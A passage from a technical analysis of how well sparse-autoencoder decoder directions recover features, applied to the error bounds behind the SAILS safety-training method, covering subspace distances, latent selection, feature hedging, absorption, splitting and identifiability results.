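For vectors of length 1, $\cos\theta = 1 - \nu^2/2$. Nobody knows the number of safety features $r$, but SAILS uses 16 adapter directions, so 16 is a natural value to try. The published bound then becomes

$$E \leq \frac{8\nu}{\sigma_0 - 4\nu}$$

In the best case, the features are perpendicular and $\sigma_0 = 1$. Even then, the guarantee requires a positive denominator, so $\nu$ must be below 0.25, which means a cosine above 0.969 for every safety feature.

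At cosines slightly above 0.969, the bound is finite but still useless, because it is larger than the largest possible error. *On the perturbation of an $L^2$-orthogonal projection* (Xu, 2018) proves that the squared error between subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $r$ is at most $p + r$, so the error between two 16-dimensional subspaces can't exceed $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.66$. The published bound drops below this at a cosine of 0.983. It drops below 3.87, the error of the single mean-difference vector, at a cosine of 0.986, an angle of about 9 degrees.

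If the features overlap, $\sigma_0$ is smaller and the required cosines are higher. Some evidence suggests that refusal directions overlap. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of prompts, each covering a different reason models decline, such as hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions with missing information. For each set, they subtracted the average activation on 32 harmless prompts from the average on 32 prompts from the set. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though several pairs were close to perpendicular.

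If two features have cosine $c$, $\sigma_0$ is at most $\sqrt{1-c}$, and adding more features can only lower it. If safety features overlapped as much as these directions do, $\sigma_0$ would be at most about 0.63 to 0.77. But a mean difference can mix several features, and mixtures of the same perpendicular features can have high cosines with one another. Ten of the 11 sets also used harmless prompts from a shared pool, which could raise the cosines further. These results are therefore a reason to doubt that $\sigma_0 = 1$, but they aren't enough to determine its value.

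The table gives the lowest sufficient cosine for three values of $\sigma_0$. The last two rows use a sharper bound, which the next subsection explains.

| Condition, for 16 safety features | $\sigma_0 = 1$ | $\sigma_0 = 0.71$ | $\sigma_0 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published bound is finite | 0.969 | 0.984 | 0.992 |
| Published bound is below 5.66, the largest possible error | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.996 |
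| Published bound is below 3.87, the mean-difference error | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.997 |
| Published bound is below 1 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Sharper bound is below 3.87 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Sharper bound is below 1 | 0.984 | 0.992 | 0.996 |

The published bound also requires a higher cosine as the number of features grows. With perpendicular features, the cosine required to guarantee an improvement over the mean difference is 0.973 for 4 features and 0.997 for 100.

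These requirements all apply to the worst-matched safety feature, so a good average isn't enough. Suppose 15 decoder directions match perfectly and the sixteenth is perpendicular to the whole safety subspace. The average cosine is 0.94, but $\nu$ is 1.41 and the published bound doesn't apply. The actual error is only 1.41, because the estimate has 15 of the 16 dimensions right.

### The actual error at a given cosine

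We can calculate the error exactly in a simple case. Let the safety features be perpendicular, and let every decoder direction be at the same angle $\theta$ from its feature:

$$d_i = \cos\theta\, w_i + \sin\theta\, u_i$$

Suppose the error directions $u_i$ are perpendicular to each other and to the safety subspace. Then the $d_i$ are also perpendicular to each other, and each has a squared length of $\cos^2\theta$ inside the safety subspace. The trace of $P_{\hat S}P_S$ is therefore $r\cos^2\theta$, and the trace formula for the error gives

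$$E^2 = r + r - 2r\cos^2\theta = 2r\sin^2\theta, \qquad E = \sqrt{2r}\,\sin\theta$$

With 16 features, this error falls below 3.87 at a cosine of 0.73. The next table compares it with the published bound and two variations. In the first, every pair of features has a cosine of 0.5. In the second, the features are perpendicular again, but the errors in all the decoder directions point in the same direction $u$, outside the safety subspace.

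| Cosine | Published bound, perpendicular features | Error: perpendicular features, independent errors | Error: overlapping features, independent errors | Error: perpendicular features, one shared error direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | none | 4.04 | 4.53 | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | none | 3.39 | 4.00 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | none | 2.47 | 3.10 | 1.26 |
| 0.95 | none | 1.77 | 2.31 | 1.13 |
| 0.99 | 2.60 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.70 |

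Half the squared error is the total number of dimensions that the estimate misses. With perpendicular features and independent errors, it misses 3.0 of 16 dimensions at a cosine of 0.9, 5.8 at 0.8 and 8.2 at 0.7. When the features overlap, the estimate is worse at the same cosine, and the cosine at which it breaks even with the mean difference rises from 0.73 to 0.82.

Errors that all point in the same direction outside the safety subspace do much less harm than errors in independent directions, because they can tilt only one dimension of the estimate. The estimate's error then never exceeds $\sqrt2$, so the need to allow for this case does not explain why the published bound is so strict.

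Shared errors inside the safety subspace explain the strictness better. Let $m$ be the unit vector along the sum of the 16 feature directions, and suppose each decoder direction is $w_i - m/4$. Every $\nu_i$ then has length 0.25, and the decoder directions add up to zero, so they span only 15 dimensions. This is where the published bound becomes infinite. The actual error is 1, since the estimate is missing one dimension but is otherwise correct. The proof divides by the smallest singular value the decoder matrix could have, which reaches zero even though the error stays small.

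Xu lists an older result that avoids this division. For subspaces of equal dimension, it gives $E \leq \sqrt{2r}\,\nu/\sigma_0$, the tighter form derived earlier. One more step improves it. Changing a vector's length doesn't change the span, so we can shorten each decoder direction to the point closest to its feature. The distance is then $\sin\theta$, which gives

$$E \leq \frac{\sqrt{2r}\,\sin\theta}{\sigma_0}$$

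where $\theta$ is the largest of the angles. For perpendicular features, this equals the error calculated above, so independent errors outside the safety subspace are the worst case. At a cosine of 0.969, where the published bound stops working, the error is at most 1.40.

The theorem is more useful than it appears in its published form, at least if the aim is only to outperform a single mean-difference vector. Getting the error below 1, which is equivalent to missing half a dimension, still requires cosines of at least 0.984 if the SAE's errors are the worst the bound allows.

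Decoder directions that have low cosines with the features may still span the right subspace. For example, if two features have perpendicular unit directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, an SAE could have the decoder directions $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$. Each has an absolute cosine of only 0.71 with either feature, but together they span the same plane as the features. A method that uses only the span would lose nothing, but one that needs to suppress the first feature without changing the second would have the wrong directions.

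### Whether the mean difference is a fair comparison

The target of 3.87 comes from using one vector for a 16-dimensional subspace, so even a decoder direction that matched its feature perfectly would have the same error.

The error is also only slightly lower for a correct but incomplete estimate than for an empty one. An estimate with no directions has an error of $\sqrt{16} = 4$, compared with 3.87 for the mean difference. Sixteen decoder directions with cosines of 0.7 recover about half of the safety subspace, but their error in the simple case is 4.04, which is higher than with no directions.

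Other measures of distance give different results. *Schubert varieties and distances between subspaces of different dimensions* (Ye and Lim, 2014) extends the usual distance between subspaces of equal dimension to subspaces of unequal dimension. The extended distance runs from the smaller subspace to the nearest subspace of the same dimension inside the larger one, so it is zero when the larger contains the smaller. By this measure, the mean difference would have an error of 0 instead of 3.87. But the whole activation space would also have an error of 0, so we can't use this measure to tell whether an estimate is useful for fine-tuning either.

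Coverage is the share of the safety subspace $S$ that the estimate $\hat S$ captures, and purity is the share of $\hat S$ that lies in $S$. Coverage equals the trace of $P_{\hat S}P_S$ divided by the dimension of $S$, and purity equals the same trace divided by the dimension of $\hat S$.

| Estimate, for 16 perpendicular safety features in 2,304 dimensions | Coverage | Purity | Error $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
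| One mean-difference vector | 6% | 100% | 3.87 |
| 16 decoder directions, cosine 0.9, independent errors | 81% | 81% | 2.47 |
| 16 decoder directions, cosine 0.7, independent errors | 49% | 49% | 4.04 |
| The whole activation space | 100% | 0.7% | 47.8 |

Sixteen decoder directions beat the mean difference on coverage at any cosine above 0.25, but they never beat it on purity. A cosine threshold of 0.73 comes from how the Frobenius norm combines coverage and purity, and there is no particular reason to think that fine-tuning weighs them the same way.

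Using several mean differences is a fairer alternative to an SAE. If $p$ of them are linearly independent and lie in the safety subspace, their error is $\sqrt{r-p}$. To do better in the simple case, decoder directions need a cosine above

$$\sqrt{\frac{r+p}{2r}}$$

With 16 features, this threshold is 0.73 for one contrast, 0.83 for six and 0.92 for eleven. With 16 contrasts it is 1, so an SAE can't do better. Joad and colleagues obtained 11 distinct directions without an SAE, and six of their sets concern safety, content policy or professional advice.

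But averages over 32 prompts are noisy, and noise makes vectors linearly independent even when they estimate the same direction. Each set of prompts can also differ from the harmless ones in topic, so the contrasts may not lie entirely in the safety subspace. These problems make the thresholds of 0.83 and 0.92 too high for a comparison with real contrasts, though the same problems also affect the single mean difference in the SAILS theorem.

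It is also unclear whether the missing dimensions matter. Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions to the model's activations and found nearly the same trade-off each time between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

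One direction may therefore be enough to control whether a model refuses harmful requests, even if it captures only a sixteenth of the subspace. But these experiments used instruction-tuned models that already refused such requests. SAILS trains base models to refuse them, which may require directions that steering doesn't.

### When the wrong latents are selected

The error analysis so far assumes that SAILS has selected the right latents. The proof ensures this by limiting cross-talk, but even weak cross-talk can add up. Suppose a latent for cooking responds to each of the 16 safety features at a strength of 0.05, and each feature's average activity is 1 higher in unsafe responses. Cooking is equally common in safe and unsafe responses, but the cooking latent's average activity is $16 \times 0.05 = 0.8$ higher in unsafe ones. It therefore ranks above any safety-related latent with a difference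 of only 0.5.

This is the worst case, because every contribution has the same sign. Some safety features should be more active in refusals and others in harmful completions, so part of the cross-talk would cancel. If the signs were random, the typical difference would be about 0.2.

If the features are perpendicular and the decoder directions match them perfectly, a selection that misses $k$ safety features and includes $j$ unrelated ones has an error of $\sqrt{k+j}$. A selection with all 16 safety latents and 15 unrelated ones therefore has the same error as a single mean difference. In SAILS, automatic descriptions linked only about 35% of the selected latents to safety. At that ratio, a selection with all 16 safety latents would also include about 30 others, giving an error of about 5.5.

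The SAE may also have no latent for a safety feature. If a model had a million features, a dictionary of 16,384 latents would have about one latent for every 61 features. The proof requires separate latents only for the safety features, but if 4 of the 16 safety features have no latent, any estimate from the remaining 12 has an error of at least 2, even if the decoder directions are perfect.

The assumption that unrelated features have exactly the same average activity in both classes is also unrealistic, as results on reasoning show. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) ranked latents by how much their average activation differed between two classes defined by a reward signal. The differences were modest, around 0.1 in either direction, and spread across many latents. One of the two most discriminative latents the paper examined was active on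 words such as "think", "formula" and "must", but also on common function words.

Selecting latents by class contrast can also pick up vocabulary instead of the intended concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) inserted a few tokens associated with latents that earlier methods would label as reasoning features into text without reasoning. This activated many of those latents across 22 configurations. Refusals also have a stock vocabulary, so the same could happen in safety training, though neither study tested it.

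The SAE approach still works when unrelated features differ slightly between the classes, because the proof only requires a gap between the safety latents and the rest. Suppose 16 perpendicular safety features differ by 1 between the classes, and 1,000 unrelated features, perpendicular to them and to each other, differ by 0.1. With one latent per feature, a threshold of 0.5 would select exactly the 16 safety latents. The mean-difference vector would also include the unrelated features, which would make up 38% of its squared length (10 of 26 units). Latents have this advantage only if the threshold falls in the gap.

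### The directions that SAILS actually uses

SAILS doesn't use such a threshold. Its 30% share comes from a hyperparameter table and most naturally means 30% of the dictionary, or about 4,900 latents at each layer. Wang and colleagues offer a steering experiment as causal evidence. Measured toxicity fell from 0.42 to 0.28 at the strongest setting, but they amplified only 50 latents at layer 15, about 1% of the roughly 4,900 selected there.

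If the roughly 4,900 decoder directions span the whole activation space of Gemma-2-2B, the error before PCA is 47.8 for 16 safety features. If the percentage referred to a much smaller set, and SAILS selected only 490 latents with linearly independent directions, the error would still be at least $\sqrt{490-16} \approx 21.8$, and even perfect decoder alignment wouldn't bring the error below these values.

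PCA can also miss a safety feature, because it prioritises axes that many decoder directions share. If a safety feature has only one matching latent, and the match is perfect, that latent adds 1 to the total squared length along the feature's direction. The other selected latents add about 2 more if they point in random directions. By comparison, 200 formatting latents, each with a cosine of 0.3 to some common direction, add 18 along that direction, so PCA would choose the formatting axis first.

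The PCA step would capture the safety feature better if the SAE had split it among many latents. Fifty latents with a cosine of 0.8 to its direction would contribute 32 (50 × 0.8²). So the step works better when the SAE departs from the proof's picture of one latent per feature. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' suggestion that feature splitting explains the lower safety rate with a wider SAE, although splitting could also enlarge unrelated groups of latents.

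Selecting far fewer latents would bring the method closer to the theorem. Joad and colleagues averaged the decoder directions of 1 to 15 latents per refusal category into a single steering vector, and performance peaked at around 10. Smaller selections were unstable, and larger ones added noisy, lower-ranked latents. The best number for a 16-dimensional adapter could be higher, since averaging mixes all the latents into one direction. But a version of SAILS that selected 16 latents and used their span without PCA would at least follow the theorem's procedure, and its error would depend directly on the cosines in the tables above.

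## Why training pulls decoder directions away from features

An SAE can reach its lowest loss with decoder directions that don't match the features, even if every activation is an exact sum of a few feature directions. This happens when the SAE has too few latents, when its L0 is wrong, or when some features occur only together with others. In small examples where we can calculate the mismatch, the cosine between a decoder direction and its feature often falls below 0.969, the minimum the published SAILS bound requires for 16 perpendicular features.

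### One latent for two features

Suppose a model has a feature for dogs (the parent) and a feature for labradors (the child). The child is active on a share $q$ of the inputs that activate the parent, and on no others. The two features have perpendicular unit directions $p$ and $c$, and each has strength 1 when active. When the parent is active, the activation is $p$ with probability $1-q$ and $p + c$ with probability $q$.

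Now suppose the SAE has a single latent for both features, and no offset. If its decoder direction $d$ has length 1, the best strength for an activation $a$ is $d \cdot a$, which leaves a squared error of $\|a\|^2 - (d\cdot a)^2$. The lowest average error therefore comes from the direction with the highest average $(d \cdot a)^2$. For $d = \cos\theta\, p + \sin\theta\, c$, this average is

$$(1-q)\cos^2\theta + q\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2$$

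Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{1-q}$$

| Share $q$ of the parent's inputs with the child | Angle from the parent | Cosine with the parent | Average error if $d = p$ | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.994 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 17° | 0.957 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 32° | 0.851 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 40° | 0.763 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.707 | 1.00 | 0 |

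A rare child feature barely moves the direction, but the cosine drops below 0.969 once the child appears on about 21% of the parent's inputs. Better training wouldn't help, because the tilted direction has the lowest loss.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) showed that SAEs with too few latents mix correlated features, an effect called feature hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built on this work in *Sparse but Wrong*. In one experiment, they trained SAEs with 25 latents on artificial data with 50 features. At best, such an SAE could learn the 25 most common features exactly. But even with the right L0 for those 25, the latents also contained components of the rarer features.

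A missing feature doesn't always distort the rest of the dictionary. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy when training uses an L1 penalty. A feature without a latent can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each of the existing latents is off. A more specific version of a feature that has a latent can't stay there, because it is always off when the general feature is off. If a dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must therefore take on some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular. Similarly, if the most common kind of harm in the SAE's training data had no latent of its own, a latent for harmful requests would tilt towards it.

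### Too few or too many active latents

The same pull exists when every feature has its own latent but the SAE can't use enough of them at once. Consider a TopK SAE that starts with the correct directions for a set of perpendicular features. If an input has more than $K$ active features, the SAE must leave some out. Suppose it keeps latent $i$ and drops latent $j$, and we tilt latent $i$ slightly towards the missing feature:

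$$d_i = \frac{w_i + \varepsilon\, w_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

If the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the squared error in the plane of the two features becomes

$$\frac{(x_j - \varepsilon x_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

This squared error starts at $x_j^2$ and initially falls at a rate of $2x_ix_j$ as $\varepsilon$ increases. The tilt adds error on inputs where the SAE keeps both latents or where feature $j$ is inactive, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the average loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use this argument to prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum if some inputs have more than $K$ active features.

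Their smallest experiment had five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct directions and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the four features moved towards the feature they were correlated with, but not towards each other. With a correlation of −0.4, these latents moved away from that feature, and with no correlation, the features did not mix. When the L0 was below 1.7, the latents barely resembled the features.

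The theorem explains only part of this. Since $x_i$ and $x_j$ are both positive, it predicts a tilt towards the missing feature even when the features are uncorrelated, and never a tilt away. This is probably because the theorem assumes an SAE without offsets. An offset can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so a tilt helps only if the feature is more or less common than usual when latent $i$ is active. The tilt is then towards the missing feature if the correlation is positive and away from it if the correlation is negative.

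Negative mixing could be widespread in language, because most topics make most other topics less likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. Small components also add up. If a latent contains $n$ other perpendicular features, each at $\gamma$ times the strength of its own, its cosine with its own feature is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+n\gamma^2}}$$

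This is 0.976 for 20 features at 0.05, 0.91 for 20 features at 0.1, and 0.71 for 100 features at 0.1.

If a method uses the span of several decoder directions, the effect depends on which features get mixed into them. In the five-feature experiment, four latents took on the same extra direction. An error shared by many decoder directions can tilt only one dimension of their span, as calculated earlier. The span would be distorted more if each latent took on different extra features, which is likely when correlations are irregular.

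Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested irregular correlations among 50 features with a true L0 of 11. When the SAE's L0 was also 11, it recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and at 18 some were mixtures but many were still correct. A high L0 causes mixing for a different reason than a low L0 does, because the SAE can use the extra latents to build the same activation in other ways. The skewed dictionary described earlier, for example, used two latents where one was enough.

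Reconstruction error can't be used to detect an L0 that is too low. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity, which in this case would rank the correct dictionary lower. Correcting the L0 during training worked only when it started too high. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 recovered the features, while those that started at 2 and went up to 11 kept many incorrect directions.

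Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for indirect signs of it, such as the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. This average should rise when many latents contain the same extra features, and in the artificial data it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at a range of L0 values, each on 500 million tokens. The average cosine rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Performance on sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can detect a known concept, peaked at about the same L0.

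The correct L0 for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B is estimated at about 200 to 250, but most of the public SAEs surveyed have an L0 below 100. If the estimate is right, decoder directions that mix features are common in the kind of ready-made SAE that SAILS uses.

The estimate is uncertain, though. On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine hardly changes over a wide range of L0, so it is more useful for ruling out very low L0s than for finding the best one. There may not be a single best L0 either, since at an L0 of 750 the SAE's projections suggested that some latents were active too often and others not often enough. A low average cosine also doesn't guarantee correct directions, because the mixed pair from earlier, $(w_1+w_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(w_1-w_2)/\sqrt2$, is perpendicular and so adds nothing to the average.

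### Absorption

If the SAE has separate latents for dogs and labradors, the correct directions are $p$ and $c$ respectively, and a labrador input activates both latents. But the directions $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ also reconstruct every input exactly, and they need only one active latent per input. The dog latent then activates only for other dogs, and the labrador latent reconstructs labradors by itself, with activation $\sqrt2$.

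This is called feature absorption. It lowers the average number of active latents from $1+q$ to 1 and the sum of strengths on a labrador input from 2 to 1.41, so both an L0 limit and an L1 penalty favor it. The child's latent now has a cosine of 0.707 with both the child's feature and the parent's. The cosine with the child's feature is 0.45 if the parent is twice as strong as the child, and 0.89 if the parent is half as strong.

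The parent's decoder direction stays correct, but its latent stops responding to some of the inputs it should. Dorrell gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that is not active on the word "short" because a more specific latent is active instead. A monitor that relied on the general latent would miss such cases. A method that uses the span of both latents would lose nothing, since $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ span the same plane as $p$ and $c$. But if it selected only the child's latent, its direction would be an equal mix of $p$ and $c$.

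Hedging and absorption are closely related. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use an example equivalent to the dogs and labradors at $q = 0.5$ in one of their proofs. It has two latents, only one of which may be active. They fix one latent at $c$ and turn the other from $p$ towards $c$. Turning it halfway reduces the average error from 0.5 to 0.25, and the best angle from the table above reduces it to 0.19. This is enough to show that mixing helps, but absorption reduces the error to zero.

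Absorption is only complete if the two features have a fixed ratio of strengths. When the strengths vary, a partial version is still possible. For any number $\mu$,

$$x_p\, p + x_c\, c = (x_p - \mu x_c)\, p + x_c\,(c + \mu p)$$

The right-hand side is a valid code if $x_p - \mu x_c$ is never negative. If it is always positive, both latents are active on the same inputs as before, so the reconstruction and the number of active latents don't determine where $\mu$ falls in the permitted range. The child's decoder direction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$ with its feature, so it isn't determined either.

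An L1 penalty does determine $\mu$. With decoder directions of length 1, the strengths add up to $x_p + x_c(\sqrt{1+\mu^2} - \mu)$, which falls as $\mu$ rises, so the penalty favours as much absorption as the strengths allow. If the parent is always at least as strong as the child, $\mu$ can reach 1, and the cosine is 0.707 again. If the child can be up to ten times as strong as the parent, $\mu$ can reach only 0.1, and the cosine is 0.995. If the child can be stronger by any factor, $\mu$ can't be positive, so the penalty favours $\mu = 0$, which gives the correct directions.

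Dorrell derives absorption from a more general condition, that in an optimal dictionary no latent is active only when another one is. Dorrell found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on web text for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The same SAE did violate the condition on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, so its dictionary isn't optimal for those texts. An SAE trained on ordinary web text could have the same problem with harmful conversations, but Dorrell didn't test any.

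### Splitting

Splitting removes the parent's latent altogether. Suppose every text about mathematics belongs to one of $n$ branches, such as geometry or topology. If the SAE has a latent for each branch, with direction $(p + c_k)/\sqrt2$, only one latent has to be active per text, and a general mathematics latent is unnecessary. No decoder direction then has a cosine above 0.707 with the parent.

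The parent can still be recovered from the whole group. The sum of the $n$ decoder directions has a cosine of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$ with $p$, which is 0.82 for two branches and 0.95 for ten. This may be one reason Joad and colleagues' steering vectors worked best when they averaged about ten latents, although averaging would also reduce noise.

More latents don't necessarily solve the problem. Dorrell shows that with an L1 penalty and no limit on width, splitting continues until each data point has its own latent, except for points on or very near the same ray from the decoder's offset. If an input uses two latents at strengths $h_1$ and $h_2$, a single latent pointing along $h_1d_1 + h_2d_2$ gives the same reconstruction with strength $\|h_1d_1 + h_2d_2\|$. By the triangle inequality, this is less than $h_1 + h_2$ unless the two directions are the same, so the L1 penalty is lower.

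Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about parent features. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They looked for latents that were active on known categories in three hierarchies: letter prefixes, places and species. For the feature "starts with a", the match worsened as the SAEs grew, then improved in the largest ones. At every level of the hierarchies, the average match across categories was best in SAEs with 65,000 or 131,000 latents.

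The temporary decline disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest. This supports the view that a low L0 causes much of the splitting. These tests evaluated which inputs activated the latents, so they don't show whether the decoder directions were correct.

Dorrell's limit assumes an L1 penalty and unlimited latents, while Peng and colleagues' recovery theorems assume no more latents than the model has features, and as many active latents as active features. A wider SAE is therefore more likely to help if its L0 is high enough and it doesn't have far more latents than there are features. Researchers don't know how many features a language model has or how many are active at once.

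### Shrinkage and vanishing features

An L1 penalty makes an SAE underestimate a feature's strength without changing the direction of the latent that matches it. If the feature has strength $x$ and the latent has activation $h$, training minimises $(x-h)^2 + \lambda h$. The best value is $h = x - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative.

Interference can cause shrinkage without any penalty. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analyse an SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. For features that share dimensions as opposite pairs or polygons, they state a closed-form solution in which the true directions minimise the loss if the SAE has at least as many latents as features.

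The latents' strengths are still wrong when several features are active. If two features point in opposite directions with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8, the activation contains only the difference, so the latents' strengths are 0.2 and 0. Three features arranged as a triangle, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, give latent strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. SAILS's $\nu$ would be zero in both cases, but the method selects latents by their average activity, so it could miss a safety feature that often occurs with features pointing against it.

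The closed-form solution is less general than stated. In the triangle example, the activation is (0.17, 0.30), but the true directions reconstruct it as (0, 0.30). An SAE with a fourth latent could reconstruct every point in the plane exactly by pointing its decoder directions both ways along two perpendicular axes. Any rotation of these axes works equally well, so with enough latents and no sparsity penalty, perfect reconstruction is no evidence that the decoder directions match the features.

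Cui and colleagues also prove that an SAE recovers both directions and strengths if the features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. The result also requires that no two features have a positive cosine, and a space with $n$ dimensions has room for at most $2n$ such directions. In Gemma-2-2B, that limit would be 4,608 features, fewer than a third of the number of latents in the Gemma Scope SAE that SAILS uses.

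They propose weighting the reconstruction error, with smaller weights on dimensions that mix more features. This mixing can't be observed directly, so they treat higher variance as a sign that a dimension is less mixed. On artificial data with many active features, the weighted SAE estimated the features' true strengths better. On Pythia-160M, a small research language model, it raised the automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. That score measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent is active, not whether its decoder direction is closer to a feature.

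### When dictionary learning has one answer

SAEs are a form of dictionary learning, and mathematicians have worked out when dictionary learning has a unique solution. The classical results require each input to use few directions, the directions to be not too similar, and the data to contain enough different combinations of directions.

We can see how the number of active features and the similarity of their directions interact by supposing that we already know the dictionary. Let $\mu$ now be the largest absolute cosine between any two of its directions. If two different codes with at most $K$ active features give the same activation, their difference is a combination of at most $2K$ directions that adds up to zero. Take the direction with the largest coefficient. The others must cancel it, and each can cancel at most a fraction $\mu$, so $(2K-1)\mu \geq 1$. The code is therefore unique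 whenever

$$K < \frac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right)$$

In the SynthSAEBench data, the average cosine between a direction and its nearest neighbour was about 0.15. Even if no pair were closer than that, the condition would guarantee a unique code for only three active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that a later result allows on the order of $1/\mu^2$ active features, or about 44 here, up to a constant factor. That result only guarantees that the true dictionary is a local optimum, so other solutions may exist further away. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the correct L0 for Gemma-2-2B is 200 or more.

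These limits are pessimistic because they assume that all the cosines add up in the worst possible way. The restricted isometry property considers whole combinations instead. It requires that for every code $z$ with few active entries,

$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \leq \|Dz\|^2 \leq (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $\delta$ is small. In other words, small sets of directions must be almost perpendicular as a group. Random directions in a space with enough dimensions are very likely to have this property. Checking it for a given SAE is impractical, since the number of possible combinations is enormous.

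Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, make the condition easier to check by applying it only to combinations that occur in the data. They prove that, under this condition, two SAEs trained on the same distribution will have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and sign of the latents, if the reconstruction error is small on almost every input and the latents occur in varied combinations with varied strengths. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

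Standard SAEs depart from these conditions in several ways:

- ReLU and TopK SAEs usually allow only positive strengths, so they may need two opposite latents for one feature that can be positive or negative. The two have a cosine of −1, which violates the requirement that directions differ.
- The encoder computes the code in a single, nearly linear step. Finding the best sparse code is a harder problem, and a simple encoder can fail even with a perfect dictionary.
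- The reconstruction error is not close to zero. On Pythia-160M, it was between 0.15 and 0.18 for activations scaled to length 1.
- If features form a hierarchy, the data lack the required variety. The theorem needs some pairs of inputs that have only the labrador latent in common, but with the correct dictionary they would always share the dog latent too.

Nelson and colleagues tried to fix the first two problems. On artificial data, the average cosine between matched decoder directions from separate runs was 0.61 for standard TopK SAEs. It rose to 0.94 when they allowed negative strengths, and to 0.999 when they added a five-step encoder and a penalty that encourages the isometry property. Part of the first gain is due to the test data, in which features had negative strengths half the time.

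The same changes had much less effect on Pythia-160M. Agreement rose from 0.81 to 0.87 with negative strengths, then fell to 0.80 with the penalty and the new encoder, even though that version had the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. If absorption gives the lowest loss, even two perfectly trained SAEs could learn the same wrong direction.

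The strongest positive result about recovery comes from Peng and colleagues, whose uniqueness theorem for exact dictionaries came up earlier. They also prove what they call the recovery principle, which covers SAEs that have fewer latents than the model has features and reconstruct activations only approximately. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares over all features except the $m$ most common ones. If an SAE with $m$ latents has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible, it recovers every feature for which

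$$p_i \geq C\, T(m)$$

A feature counts as recovered here if some decoder direction has a cosine with it above a chosen level. The level can be anything below 1, so the theorem could in principle guarantee the 0.969 or 0.99 that SAILS needs, though the constant $C$ depends on the level. The theorem also guarantees that the latent is active on nearly the right inputs. A narrow SAE therefore still learns the most common features with little distortion if the features it leaves out are rare enough in total.

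The theorem assumes that the SAE uses the true number of active features and that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other. The second assumption fails for hierarchies, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for them, which guarantees the activations but not the decoder directions. Because of the freedom in $\mu$ described above, the child's latent can be active on exactly the right inputs while its decoder direction contains an unknown amount of the parent's direction.

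The guarantee may also cover few features. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i^2$, an SAE with $m$ latents provably recovers on the order of $\sqrt m$ features. For 16,384 latents, that is 128 times an unknown constant. Peng and colleagues recovered far more in simulations, so the bound is probably loose. But features for particular kinds of harmful request are likely to be rare in general web text, so they would be among the last the guarantee covers. Training the SAE on data with many such requests would raise their frequency.

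Peng and colleagues' experiments on embedding models are consistent with the recovery principle. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. But they used a cosine threshold of 0.7 for a match, so a child feature's true direction and its fully absorbed version would count as a match, since the cosine between them is 0.707.

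## Recovery tests on synthetic data

The effects of too few latents, a wrong L0 and correlated features could be small in a full-sized dictionary, or they could ruin most of it. To measure them, we need the true feature directions, and only synthetic data comes with those, as Chanin (2026) points out in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

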